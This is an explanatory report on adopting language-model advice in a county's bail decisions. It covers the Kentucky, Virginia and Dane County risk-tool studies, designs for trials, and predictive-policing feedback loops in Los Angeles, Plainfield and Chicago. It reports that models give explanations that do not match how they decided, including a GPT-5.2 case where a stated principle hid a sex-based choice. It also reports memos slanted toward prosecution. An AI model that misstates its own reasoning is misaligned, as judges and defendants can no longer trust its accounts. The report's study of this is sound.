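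gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the guesses are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides.

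This is consistent with the parole result, because even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong guesses uncorrected. In 6 to 8 percent of the largest models' cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A judge who read only the first explanation would have seen no sign that sex had affected the answer.

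That example is alarming but not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in race or sex were no more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading, while changes in education were about 1.4 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the important facts, rather than hiding social bias. A pretrial file contains far more facts than these profiles, so a model explaining a prediction based on one could leave out more.

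A defence lawyer might ask the model what would have to be different for this defendant to count as low-risk. Mayne reported in 2025 that models could not reliably answer such questions about their own decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to change a text just enough to reverse their own answer, then gave them the edited text to see whether the answer changed. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers first asked a model to identify its key reasons, its edits matched human judgments of the evidence better but reversed its answer less often. A county that revises its prompt until the reasons sound sensible to lawyers could therefore make them less faithful to how the model decides.

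### Testing the reasons on a case file

A reviewer can check a stated reason with a counterfactual test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this method. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 runs. An investigating model suggested that the names "max" and "min" in the code might be causing the error. With neutral names, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. The researchers treated the written explanations as hypotheses and relied on the measured effects of the edits.

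Suppose the county's model rates a defendant as high risk and lists his two missed hearings as the reason. The reviewer runs the model 30 times on each of four versions of his file, with these hypothetical results.

| Version of the file | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Original | 44 percent |
| Missed hearings removed | 43 percent |
| "Well known to officers" removed | 33 percent |
| Both removed | 32 percent |

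If single estimates have a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points between two averages. The missed hearings therefore made little or no detectable difference, while a police remark absent from the stated reasons added about 11 points.

As with a name swap, the reviewer has to make each deletion throughout the file. Removing one fact may not change the estimate if the other is enough to keep it high, so the last version removes both. A deletion can also leave an odd gap in the file, so a neutral replacement, such as a record of hearings attended, is worth trying as well.

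Another test is to ask the model to justify the opposite conclusion. If it argues just as convincingly that the same defendant is low-risk, the persuasiveness of its first explanation is no evidence for the original estimate. This doesn't prove that the first explanation misrepresented how the model reached its estimate, because a good lawyer can also argue either side. But the second explanation may include facts in the defendant's favour that the first omitted.

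The investigations by Karvonen and colleagues cost roughly one to two dollars each, although long case files would cost more. The researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another model predict which edits would change the answer. For now, the county should rely on rerunning the model instead of buying software marketed as a way to see its reasoning.

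### Invented and misread facts

Reasons can also be factually wrong. A model might count one arrest twice because two documents mention it, attribute a co-defendant's record to the defendant, or mention a weapon that is not in the file. These errors resemble wrong entries on a COMPAS form, but they are harder to find because a false sentence can appear anywhere in the reasons and usually reads as smoothly as a true one.

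An error may enter the file before the county's model processes it. Calder and colleagues describe how a model that drafts witness statements could add a detail that makes a weak case look stronger, leading to a charge that should never have been brought. An added detail could also ruin a strong case if the defence finds it and uses it to discredit the witness. These examples illustrate possible harm without measuring how often it happens. If a police force and a court both use language models, the court's model may treat a detail invented by the police force's model as evidence.

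The county can require the model to give a page number and an exact quotation for every fact it cites. A simple program can confirm that the words are on the page, but a person still has to check what they mean. "Arrested for robbery in 2019" may be an accurate quotation even though the next page shows that prosecutors dropped the case. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no quotation to check. To find them, staff would need to make their own lists of the important facts in a sample of files and compare those lists with the model's summaries.

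### What imperfect reasons are still worth

A language model's reasons are easier to test than a judge's in one respect, because the model can be rerun with a piece of information removed. This is a reason to demand faithful reasons from a model, even if that may seem unfair when judges' own reasons are incomplete. At sentencing, the judge in Loomis's case gave the COMPAS risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. At a later hearing, he said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, but nobody could rerun the sentencing without the assessment to check.

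Reasons about a particular case also give the defence something to answer. If the reasons include two missed hearings, the lawyer can produce a hospital record showing that the defendant was in surgery on one of those dates. COMPAS's bar charts gave Loomis nothing comparable to dispute. Being able to respond in this way helps the defence even when the reasons do not fully describe how the model reached its estimate.

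But disproving a reason helps only if the estimate then changes. When an entry in the PSA is corrected, simple arithmetic gives the new score. With a language model, the lawyer could disprove the missed hearings and the 44 percent estimate might barely change, because it came mostly from the police remark. The judge might then discount the estimate even though the correction had barely affected it, or keep relying on it even though nobody had stated its main basis.

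The county should therefore give the defence the prompt, the model version and the full file that the model read, along with the right to have the model run again on a corrected file. The new estimate should be an average over the same number of runs as the original. All this has to happen before the bail hearing, because a defendant who successfully challenges the estimate a month later may have spent that month in jail.

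## Measuring what judges and officials do with the advice

A language model could pass every check described so far and still not improve the county's bail decisions. The judge might ignore its estimate, accept it only when it matches what the judge already thinks, or accept it when it is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the effect of advice on decisions as a separate question from accuracy. Where researchers have measured that effect, it has been much smaller than the gains suggested by simulations of New York bail cases.

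Many of these studies count overrides, decisions in which a judge or official departs from the tool's recommendation. An override can correct the tool's mistake or introduce a new one, so the count measures how closely people follow the tool but not whether they decide well.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In June 2011, a Kentucky law known as HB463 changed the advice judges receive when they set bail. Megan Stevenson published the first study of the law in 2018, comparing trends before and after it took effect. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

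Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a detail of the law to find out why the advice had any effect. Kentucky judges already received each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011. For defendants with scores from 0 to 13, the law added a recommendation not to set money bail. It added no recommendation for those with scores of 14 or more, so their cases show what would probably have happened anyway. The effect of the recommendation is then

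(change in lenient decisions for scores of 0 to 13) − (change for scores of 14 or more),

where a lenient decision is one without money bail. Across about 142,000 cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half.

Albright also compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. But they were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and they had already been 6.1 points more likely to get lenient bail before there were any recommendations. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation itself.

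The recommendation was based on a prediction that judges already had, so it should not have changed their decisions if they used it only as information about risk. Albright suggests that it protected them from some of the blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can share responsibility with the legislature that wrote the recommendation.

One objection is that some judges may have ignored the predictions until the law drew attention to them. Albright estimates that judges had consulted them in about 81 percent of cases. She therefore looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, since a judge would learn nothing new about them from a "low risk" label. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This makes the idea of cover plausible but does not prove it, because judges who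 simply felt they should respect the legislature's wishes would have behaved the same way.

The recommendation also created a racial gap. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, differences in scores would have made Black defendants 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

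Most of this came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis accounted for each judge responding differently to the law, the racial difference in the effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. A statewide tool can therefore widen a racial gap even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, and an audit of one courtroom would not reveal it.

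### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and for sex offenders. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These people are nearly identical, so a sharp difference between their sentences must come mainly from the recommendation.

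Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for a recommendation of diversion, meaning an alternative to jail or prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders who scored just high enough for the longer sentencing range were 6 percentage points more likely to be jailed than those who scored just below the cutoff, and their sentences were 34 percent longer. Judges clearly paid attention to the scores, but fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion received it.

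Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders covered by the policy with those who were not, before and after it began. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges choose whom to jail. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version they published in 2024, they again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

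Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Relative to older defendants, the policy made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be jailed and lengthened their sentences by 12 percent. If judges had fully followed the tool, those figures would have been 15 points and 53 percent. By protecting young defendants, judges gave up much of the crime reduction the tool could have delivered. Many people would think the judges were right, although a researcher who cared only about reoffending would record this as poor judgment.

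Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so the data did not support another possible explanation, that jail made high-risk people more likely to offend later and cancelled out the benefit of confining them. Weak prediction may have mattered more, because even under ideal conditions, predictions built from the Virginia data explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. The scores still sorted people by risk, but it is unclear how much they added to what judges already knew.

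For sex offenders, the policy authorised only longer sentences, yet their sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if a person they had treated leniently reoffended. Albright suggests that judges in Kentucky had the same kind of protection, but in Virginia it worked against the state's aim.

Racial disparities did not change measurably across Virginia as a whole, although the data are consistent with a moderate increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants with the same high score.

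### When overrides help

Some judges have information that a tool lacks, so their overrides can improve on its advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this with bail cases that a court had assigned to 62 judges at random, which made the judges' results comparable. In the 2023 version of their paper, about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10 percent did better.

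Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, to find the reason, the researchers searched the case reports for details the algorithm had not used, including homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. These details helped predict the decisions of the better judges, who were much less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of future misconduct.

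One-tenth of 62 is only about six judges, so this account of what good judges do is tentative. It matters for the county's proposal because a language model that reads the whole file would have both kinds of detail. The model might give the aggravating circumstances their proper weight, which most judges fail to do. It might also count an out-of-state address against a defendant, as the weaker judges do, and present that judgment confidently.

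Pretrial officers, who administer risk assessments, can override the recommended result, as judges can. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, observed these officers and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. A county that records only the judge's decision could therefore credit or blame the tool for advice that an officer had already changed.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

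The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare groups that differ in some respects. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly selecting the cases in which judges received the PSA. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial was the first randomised field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Imai and colleagues published an analysis of it in 2023, and Ben-Michael and colleagues published another in 2025.

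The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA's recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. The result was the same across sex and race.

The 70 percent figure is easy to misread because judges would often have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation. If 65 percent of decisions in the group without the PSA had matched what it would have recommended, the advice would have increased agreement by only 5 percentage points. The county needs this comparison too, so it should run a trial that generates the model's estimate for every case and hides it from the judge in some of them.

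A null result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the court divided the 1,891 cases about equally and 30 percent of defendants had the outcome in question, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4 percentage points. The trial is strong evidence against a large effect of the PSA in that court, but it could easily have missed a 2-point improvement.

Following the PSA's recommendations more often would not necessarily have improved judges' decisions. Judges in Dane County chose between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large one. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the recommendations in every case would have produced more errors than the judges made alone, and in particular more false positives, in which people had to post cash bail unnecessarily.

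In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies from other places and found more favourable results, though they rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and judged the evidence weak overall. The odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. Those ratios would correspond to a drop in incarceration from, for example, 40 percent of defendants to about 30 percent, and a drop in reoffending from 20 percent to about 17.5 percent. These would be valuable gains, but places that adopt a risk tool often change other policies at the same time, so a simple before-and-after estimate of the tool's effect also includes the effects of those changes.

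### When the score decides

Albright arranges uses of prediction on a scale with four positions. In the first, officials get no algorithmic information. In the second they get a prediction, and in the third a prediction with a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule turns the score directly into the decision. Kentucky moved from the second position to the third in 2011. Louisiana has moved parole eligibility to the fourth. Under its law, a moderate risk score barred the nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner from parole.

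A fixed rule that binds every judge to the algorithm's recommendation has advantages. In Kentucky, it would have eliminated the racial gap in lenient bail among people with low and moderate scores. It also prevents overrides by judges who do worse than the algorithm.

Under a binding rule, officials cannot correct a rating that is too high. Suppose a tool rates 100 people too high, and officials with a choice would notice and correct 30 of those ratings. If the rule is binding, all 100 people bear the consequences. In Louisiana, a score that is too low only makes a prisoner eligible for parole, so the board can still refuse release, but a score that is too high prevents the board from considering the case at all.

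A binding rule is harder to defend with a language model than with a points table, because the model's output can vary between runs, and a defendant near the cutoff could lose his liberty depending on which run the county used. The county's proposal leaves the decision with the judge, which is better, provided the judge sometimes disagrees with the model in practice.

### Officials who ignore the advice

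In several places, the advice has hardly been used. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders new software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had said they were strongly interested, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing.

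Interviews and a prediction quiz pointed to several reasons. Defenders were used to their existing methods and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even though its predictions were more accurate than their intuition. The software's design also raised ethical questions that reduced trust. A language model that reads the whole file would partly address the complaint about missing information, but it would not change defenders' habits.

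Pennsylvania's sentencing tool met similar resistance. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines how judges there responded to it. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their most common reason for not using the tool was that it was unhelpful. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed its most controversial features, including the display of risk scores to judges. This made the tool less dangerous but left it with little to offer. It only prompted judges to order more information, usually a presentence report, about people at low or high risk, and none of the judges interviewed wanted to change how they ordered reports.

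Other judges do use such tools, but *Judging Risk* reports that judges' use of risk assessment varies widely and that a survey found their attitudes to it divided. Some judges may feel that the advice protects them, while others may be reluctant to use it partly out of concern for their reputation. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines judges' concern for legitimacy. A score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can discredit both the tool and the judge who relied on it.

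### Advice written as prose

Laboratory studies of how people use risk scores provide a baseline. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk estimates predicted more accurately than people who did not, but much less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, although its effects differed by race for high-risk defendants. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

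These participants were lay people who saw only a score. The county's judge might also see a paragraph, which can influence a decision in ways that a number cannot. It affects which facts the judge thinks about first. A busy judge can also adopt its wording as the court's own reasons, even though those reasons may not be what produced the estimate. A judge who has learned that the actual rate tends to be 40 percent when the tool estimates 60 can adjust for the error, but nobody has an equivalent correction for a persuasive paragraph.

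A randomised Anthropic study of expert analysts, which Zhang and Coston cite, offers evidence that professionals may defer to language models. Each analyst's AI agent was randomly assigned a preference. Across all their choices, including which people to study and how to weight the data, the analysts followed that preference 86 percent of the time.

Random assignment makes this result more worrying than a high rate of agreement alone, because an option's merits cannot explain why analysts chose it mainly when their agent favoured it. But the choices were judgment calls, which can have several defensible answers, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. The analysts were also working through the agent, so rejecting its preference may have meant redoing work, whereas a judge who reads a paragraph of advice and then announces a decision loses nothing by disagreeing with it.

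A model's tendencies therefore matter, and in criminal cases its advice may favour one side. Pulvino and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos about 20 real police reports of shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to distribute. They varied the suspect's race and name, whether the memo took a prosecutor's or a defence lawyer's point of view, and whether the prompt gave a little or a lot of background. They also made a second version of each report with a clear legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional act by the police.

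The model consistently recommended prosecution over diversion or dismissal, even when the prompt came from the defence, when there was hardly any evidence and when the police had broken the law. The researchers had expected racial bias, but the differences between Black and white suspects were not stark.

The study is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is now. Its more than 140,000 memos make the results very precise for the 20 reports it used, but 20 reports is still a small sample. It also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old, and newer models may well recognise an illegal search more reliably. Pulvino and colleagues expect later models to have slants too, and add that a model sensitive enough to notice legal details might also react more to a suspect's name.

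No prosecutors read the memos, so their effect on charging is unknown. It would depend on the memos' slant and how prosecutors responded to it. Suppose an office would normally drop 30 of every 100 cases, and the model recommends charging in all 100. If prosecutors followed the recommendation in half of those 30 cases, the office would charge 15 more people. People in the office would find this slant hard to notice, because in the other 70 cases the memo would match the prosecutor's own judgment.

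The county could look for a similar slant with the method Pulvino and colleagues used. Staff would ask the model to assess the same files for the court, the prosecution and the defence. They would also add to the files a fact that plainly favours release, such as a witness withdrawing the accusation. If the added fact doesn't make the assessment more favourable, the judge should not see the assessment.

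Consistent advice can look like good advice. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Compared with the judges' sentences, the models' varied less and were closer to the judges' average. The researchers treat this as a sign of greater accuracy, though they accept that nobody knows the correct sentence.

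That inference is weak, because almost any steady answer near the middle would pass the test. If four judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, they differ from their average of 5 years by 2 years on average. A model that always answers "6 years" differs from it by only 1, whatever the facts of the case. The study also does not measure reliance, because the judges did not see the models' answers. It does suggest that advice from one model could bring different judges closer together. That would be welcome if the model were right, but would spread the same mistake through the whole court if it were wrong.

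### Over-reliance and disuse

Disuse of the older tools is better documented than overreliance on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over the years. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that judges will simply obey a machine, but it doesn't establish how judges would respond to other kinds of advice.

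The public defenders and the data analysts behaved in opposite ways, perhaps partly because of the effort involved. A defender had to fit another piece of software into a busy day, whereas an analyst would have had to stop the agent and choose differently. If effort was part of the reason, where the county puts the model's assessment could matter as much as its accuracy. Judges may never open a separate screen, but they will probably read a paragraph at the top of the bail report, and on a day with 40 hearings some may read little else.

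The two problems also call for different responses. If judges ignore good advice, the county can show them the model's local record or stop paying for the model. If they follow bad advice, the county has to change what they see, for instance by removing the paragraph and keeping the percentage. The county cannot tell in advance which problem it will have, and it may have both, each with different judges.

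### A trial for the county

The county can start with old files, which puts no one at risk. Judges would read past cases with the outcomes removed and receive advice that the researchers have randomly made higher or lower than the model's real estimate. Anthropic's researchers assigned preferences to their agents for the same reason. If bad advice moves judges' decisions as far as good advice does, the judges are not checking it. Altering advice this way would be unacceptable in a real hearing, where a false estimate could put someone in jail.

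The next step is a trial in live cases. For each defendant, the judge first reads the file and writes down an estimate of the chance of rearrest and a provisional decision. A computer then randomly assigns the case to one of three groups, in which the judge sees nothing more, the model's percentage, or the percentage with the model's written assessment. The judge then makes the final decision. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding the written assessment. If the county already uses the PSA, judges in every group should see it, because the trial is meant to test whether the model improves on current practice.

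The first estimate makes it possible to measure how much the advice moved the judge:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

A judge who first estimates the risk at 20 percent, sees the model's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 25 percent has given the advice a weight of 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge accepted it completely. The measure is unreliable when the judge's first estimate is almost the same as the model's, so the county should leave those cases out of the average.

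Writing down an estimate may itself make judges more careful, or more stubborn, so judges in the group without advice have to write one too. The county could also skip the estimate in a random share of cases to see whether writing it changes decisions.

Next come the results for defendants. The table shows three invented groups, with two different ways in which the advice might appear to work.

| | No advice | Advice improves the choice of whom to detain | Advice only increases detention |
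|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detained | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Released | 700 | 700 | 640 |
| Rearrested | 140 | 119 | 128 |
| Share of released defendants rearrested | 20 percent | 17 percent | 20 percent |

Rearrests fall in both groups with advice. In the last column, they fall only because judges jailed 60 more people, who were no riskier than the ones they released. A vendor could still truthfully advertise this as a fall in crime of almost 9 percent. The county should therefore report detention and rearrest together, for everyone in each group. If one falls and the other does not rise, decisions have improved. If they move in opposite directions, the county must again weigh a missed offence against a needless detention.

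Randomisation also helps when detention prevents the county from seeing what a defendant would have done if released. The county cannot tell whether each override to detention was right, but it can compare the groups' totals, because the groups were alike before the judges saw any advice.

The trial has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs about

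n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

defendants. Detecting the fall from 140 to 119 rearrests per 1,000 would take about 4,000 defendants in each group, or more than four times the likely size of each group in Dane County. Finding out whether the benefit differs between two racial groups of equal size would take four times as many again, if the difference were as large as the benefit itself. Most counties would have to run the trial jointly with others.

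A trial needs even more defendants when judges often don't look at the advice. If they look at it in only one case in five, the average effect shrinks to a fifth, and the trial needs 25 times as many defendants to detect it. Low use is in effect why the experiment with public defenders failed. The system should log whether the judge opened the assessment, and the county should run a short pilot to confirm that judges read it before paying for a full trial.

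Judges' behaviour is easier to measure than crime. About 550 decisions per racial group would be enough to distinguish an override rate of 30 percent for one group from 38 percent for the other. The county should compare overrides among defendants with similar risk estimates, and analyse overrides towards release separately from those towards detention. It should also compare judges with one another, because most of the racial difference in Kentucky arose between judges rather than within any one judge's cases.

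Randomising by case can understate the effect of the advice. A judge who sees advice based heavily on missed hearings may start to give them more weight in all cases, including those without advice, which would make the groups more alike. Randomising by courtroom would avoid this, but a county with eight judges would in effect have a sample of eight. Randomising by case is usually better, with a check on whether decisions made without advice drift during the trial.

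The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, since the early response faded in Kentucky and Virginia. A reasonable minimum would be a year of hearings with the same model and prompt, with every case followed until it closes. If the vendor replaces the model during the trial, the county should analyse the results for each model separately.

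## Tracing how police predictions shape later crime records

The county's trial would count rearrests, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom they watch. If a prediction influences either, it can change the records that the county later uses to check the prediction. In a feedback loop, a tool's output changes the records later used to run, train or judge the tool. Researchers have studied such loops most closely in predictive policing, where officers go to places identified by a forecast and record what they find there. The loop can start only if police act on the forecasts, and many departments hardly did.

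### The PredPol trials in Los Angeles and Kent

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known patrol forecasts. Its method borrows from earthquake science, in which one tremor makes others nearby more likely for a while. The software divides a city into boxes about 150 metres wide. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

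where μₙ is the box's usual rate, estimated from the past year, and the sum covers earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime adds θω to the rate, and the addition fades at a speed set by ω. If ω were 0.1 per day, it would halve about every seven days. In the trials, the software listed the 20 boxes with the highest rates for each shift.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the software with police crime analysts. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. The researchers first tested boxes that officers had not received, because a patrol might prevent the predicted crime. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes.

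| Place | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent, England | 9.8 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Sevenoaks, Kent, England | 6.8 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7 percent | 2.1 percent |

The software clearly chose better boxes than the analysts did, but the analysts did only about as well as a simple map of the past week's crimes. In Los Angeles, 62 percent of the software's boxes were unchanged after 30 days, compared with 3 percent of the analyst's, so part of the software's advantage may come from keeping its boxes on places that have a lot of crime year after year.

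The researchers then tested whether the forecasts reduced crime in three Los Angeles divisions. On each of 510 days, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random, and did not know that there were two kinds. The study's best-known result is that patrols using the software reduced crime by 7.4 percent.

That figure is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a regression of daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the boxes, which found about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes, and not from a comparison of the two kinds of day. The researchers randomised the maps but not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers visited boxes when they had time to spare, and they would have had less spare time on days with many crimes. Crime could therefore be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols prevented none of it.

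The trial's published counts of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles allow a simpler comparison.

| Division | Crimes per day, software's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Crime was almost the same whichever map officers used. The regression implies that the software's map should have reduced crime by about 4 percent more than the analyst's. The trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably, so a modest benefit is possible but unproven. The study's 7.4 percent figure estimates the difference between patrolling the software's boxes and not patrolling them at all, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes it as an advantage over patrols guided by analysts.

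In a 2012 experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, three police districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime in the coming month, and three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) also found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

With only six districts, the Shreveport experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The three districts that used the maps also used them differently. In two of them, which shared a commander, crime fell 35 percent relative to the control districts during the first four months. Officers in those two put in far more hours than officers in the third, and questioned people about recent property crimes. Their effort then dropped and the gain disappeared, so the gain may have come from the officers'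 extra work rather than the maps.

### How a good trial and a poor hit rate fit together

The news organisation The Markup tested the same company's forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,631 predictions from 2018, each for a type of crime, a place and a shift of almost 12 hours. The reporters left out places that officers had visited. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5 percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1 percent for burglary.

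Plainfield received 80 predictions a day but recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, or about one a day. If each crime had matched a different prediction, 1.4 percent of the predictions would have been right. The software correctly predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 percent.

The Los Angeles figures are similar when counted the same way. In the Southwest test, the software had 46 successes in about 4,680 boxes, or roughly one crime per 100. A company can truthfully advertise that its software caught 2.2 times as much crime as an analyst, and a reporter can just as truthfully write that about 99 percent of its predictions were wrong. The company is comparing shares of crime caught, while the reporter is using the positive predictive value, which is low for almost any rare event.

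Neither figure shows whether the software is worth having. A wrong prediction might take up 20 minutes of an officer's time, the average length of a visit in the Los Angeles trial, which is not much if the visits prevent burglaries. It does more harm if officers stop people there without good reason. The software's value also depends on what officers already know. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote in 2019 that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

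### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013, Chicago's police department sent district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a model rated at high risk of being killed. The first version counted how often police had arrested someone together with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person, and gave more weight to recent links.

In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) followed the people on the list for a year. Three of them were among the city's 405 homicide victims. People on the list had a 0.7 percent risk of being killed, which the researchers put at 233 times that of the average resident, but more than 99 percent of the victims were not on the list.

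People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it. Commanders had received almost no guidance, and most told officers to make contact with the people listed. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, describe how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit further crimes.

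But people on the list were 2.9 times as likely as a matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Those arrests involved only nine people on the list and five in the comparison group, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. As an explanation, police told the researchers that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. The researchers found no sign that the list had caused more shootings, though dates were missing for four of the nine cases.

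If that explanation is right, the list changed the records that people would use to judge it. BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago* reported that the police responded to the study by saying the tool's predictive power had since improved. The developers had said that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version of the list became involved in gun violence within 18 months, as victims or offenders. Some offenders are identified only when they are arrested, so part of that apparent accuracy could come from officers looking for suspects on the list. Saunders and colleagues did not test this, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

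### Why departments stopped

Chicago had ended the programme by January 2020, when the city published the Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police department had received $3.8 million in federal grants for the models. The office's announcement, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, lists concerns including unreliable scores, badly trained officers and a lack of controls.

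Plainfield stopped because its police department had rarely, if ever, used the forecasts, according to what a captain told The Markup for *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The department had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second. The Markup asked 37 other departments whether any arrest had resulted directly from a prediction, and none could name one. When Elgin complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

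Geolitica did not announce any success that answered these doubts, and it arranged to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the crime prediction code.

Forecasts can lead to responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the data to choose lots for new homes, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. This kind of response also avoids a feedback loop, because it doesn't produce arrests that would be added to crime records.

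### How a loop keeps an error alive

Police records contain incidents that residents report, such as burglaries, and incidents that officers discover on patrol, such as drug possession. Which incidents officers discover depends on where they patrol. If software learns from those incidents and then decides where officers go, the incidents they discover can seem to confirm its forecasts.

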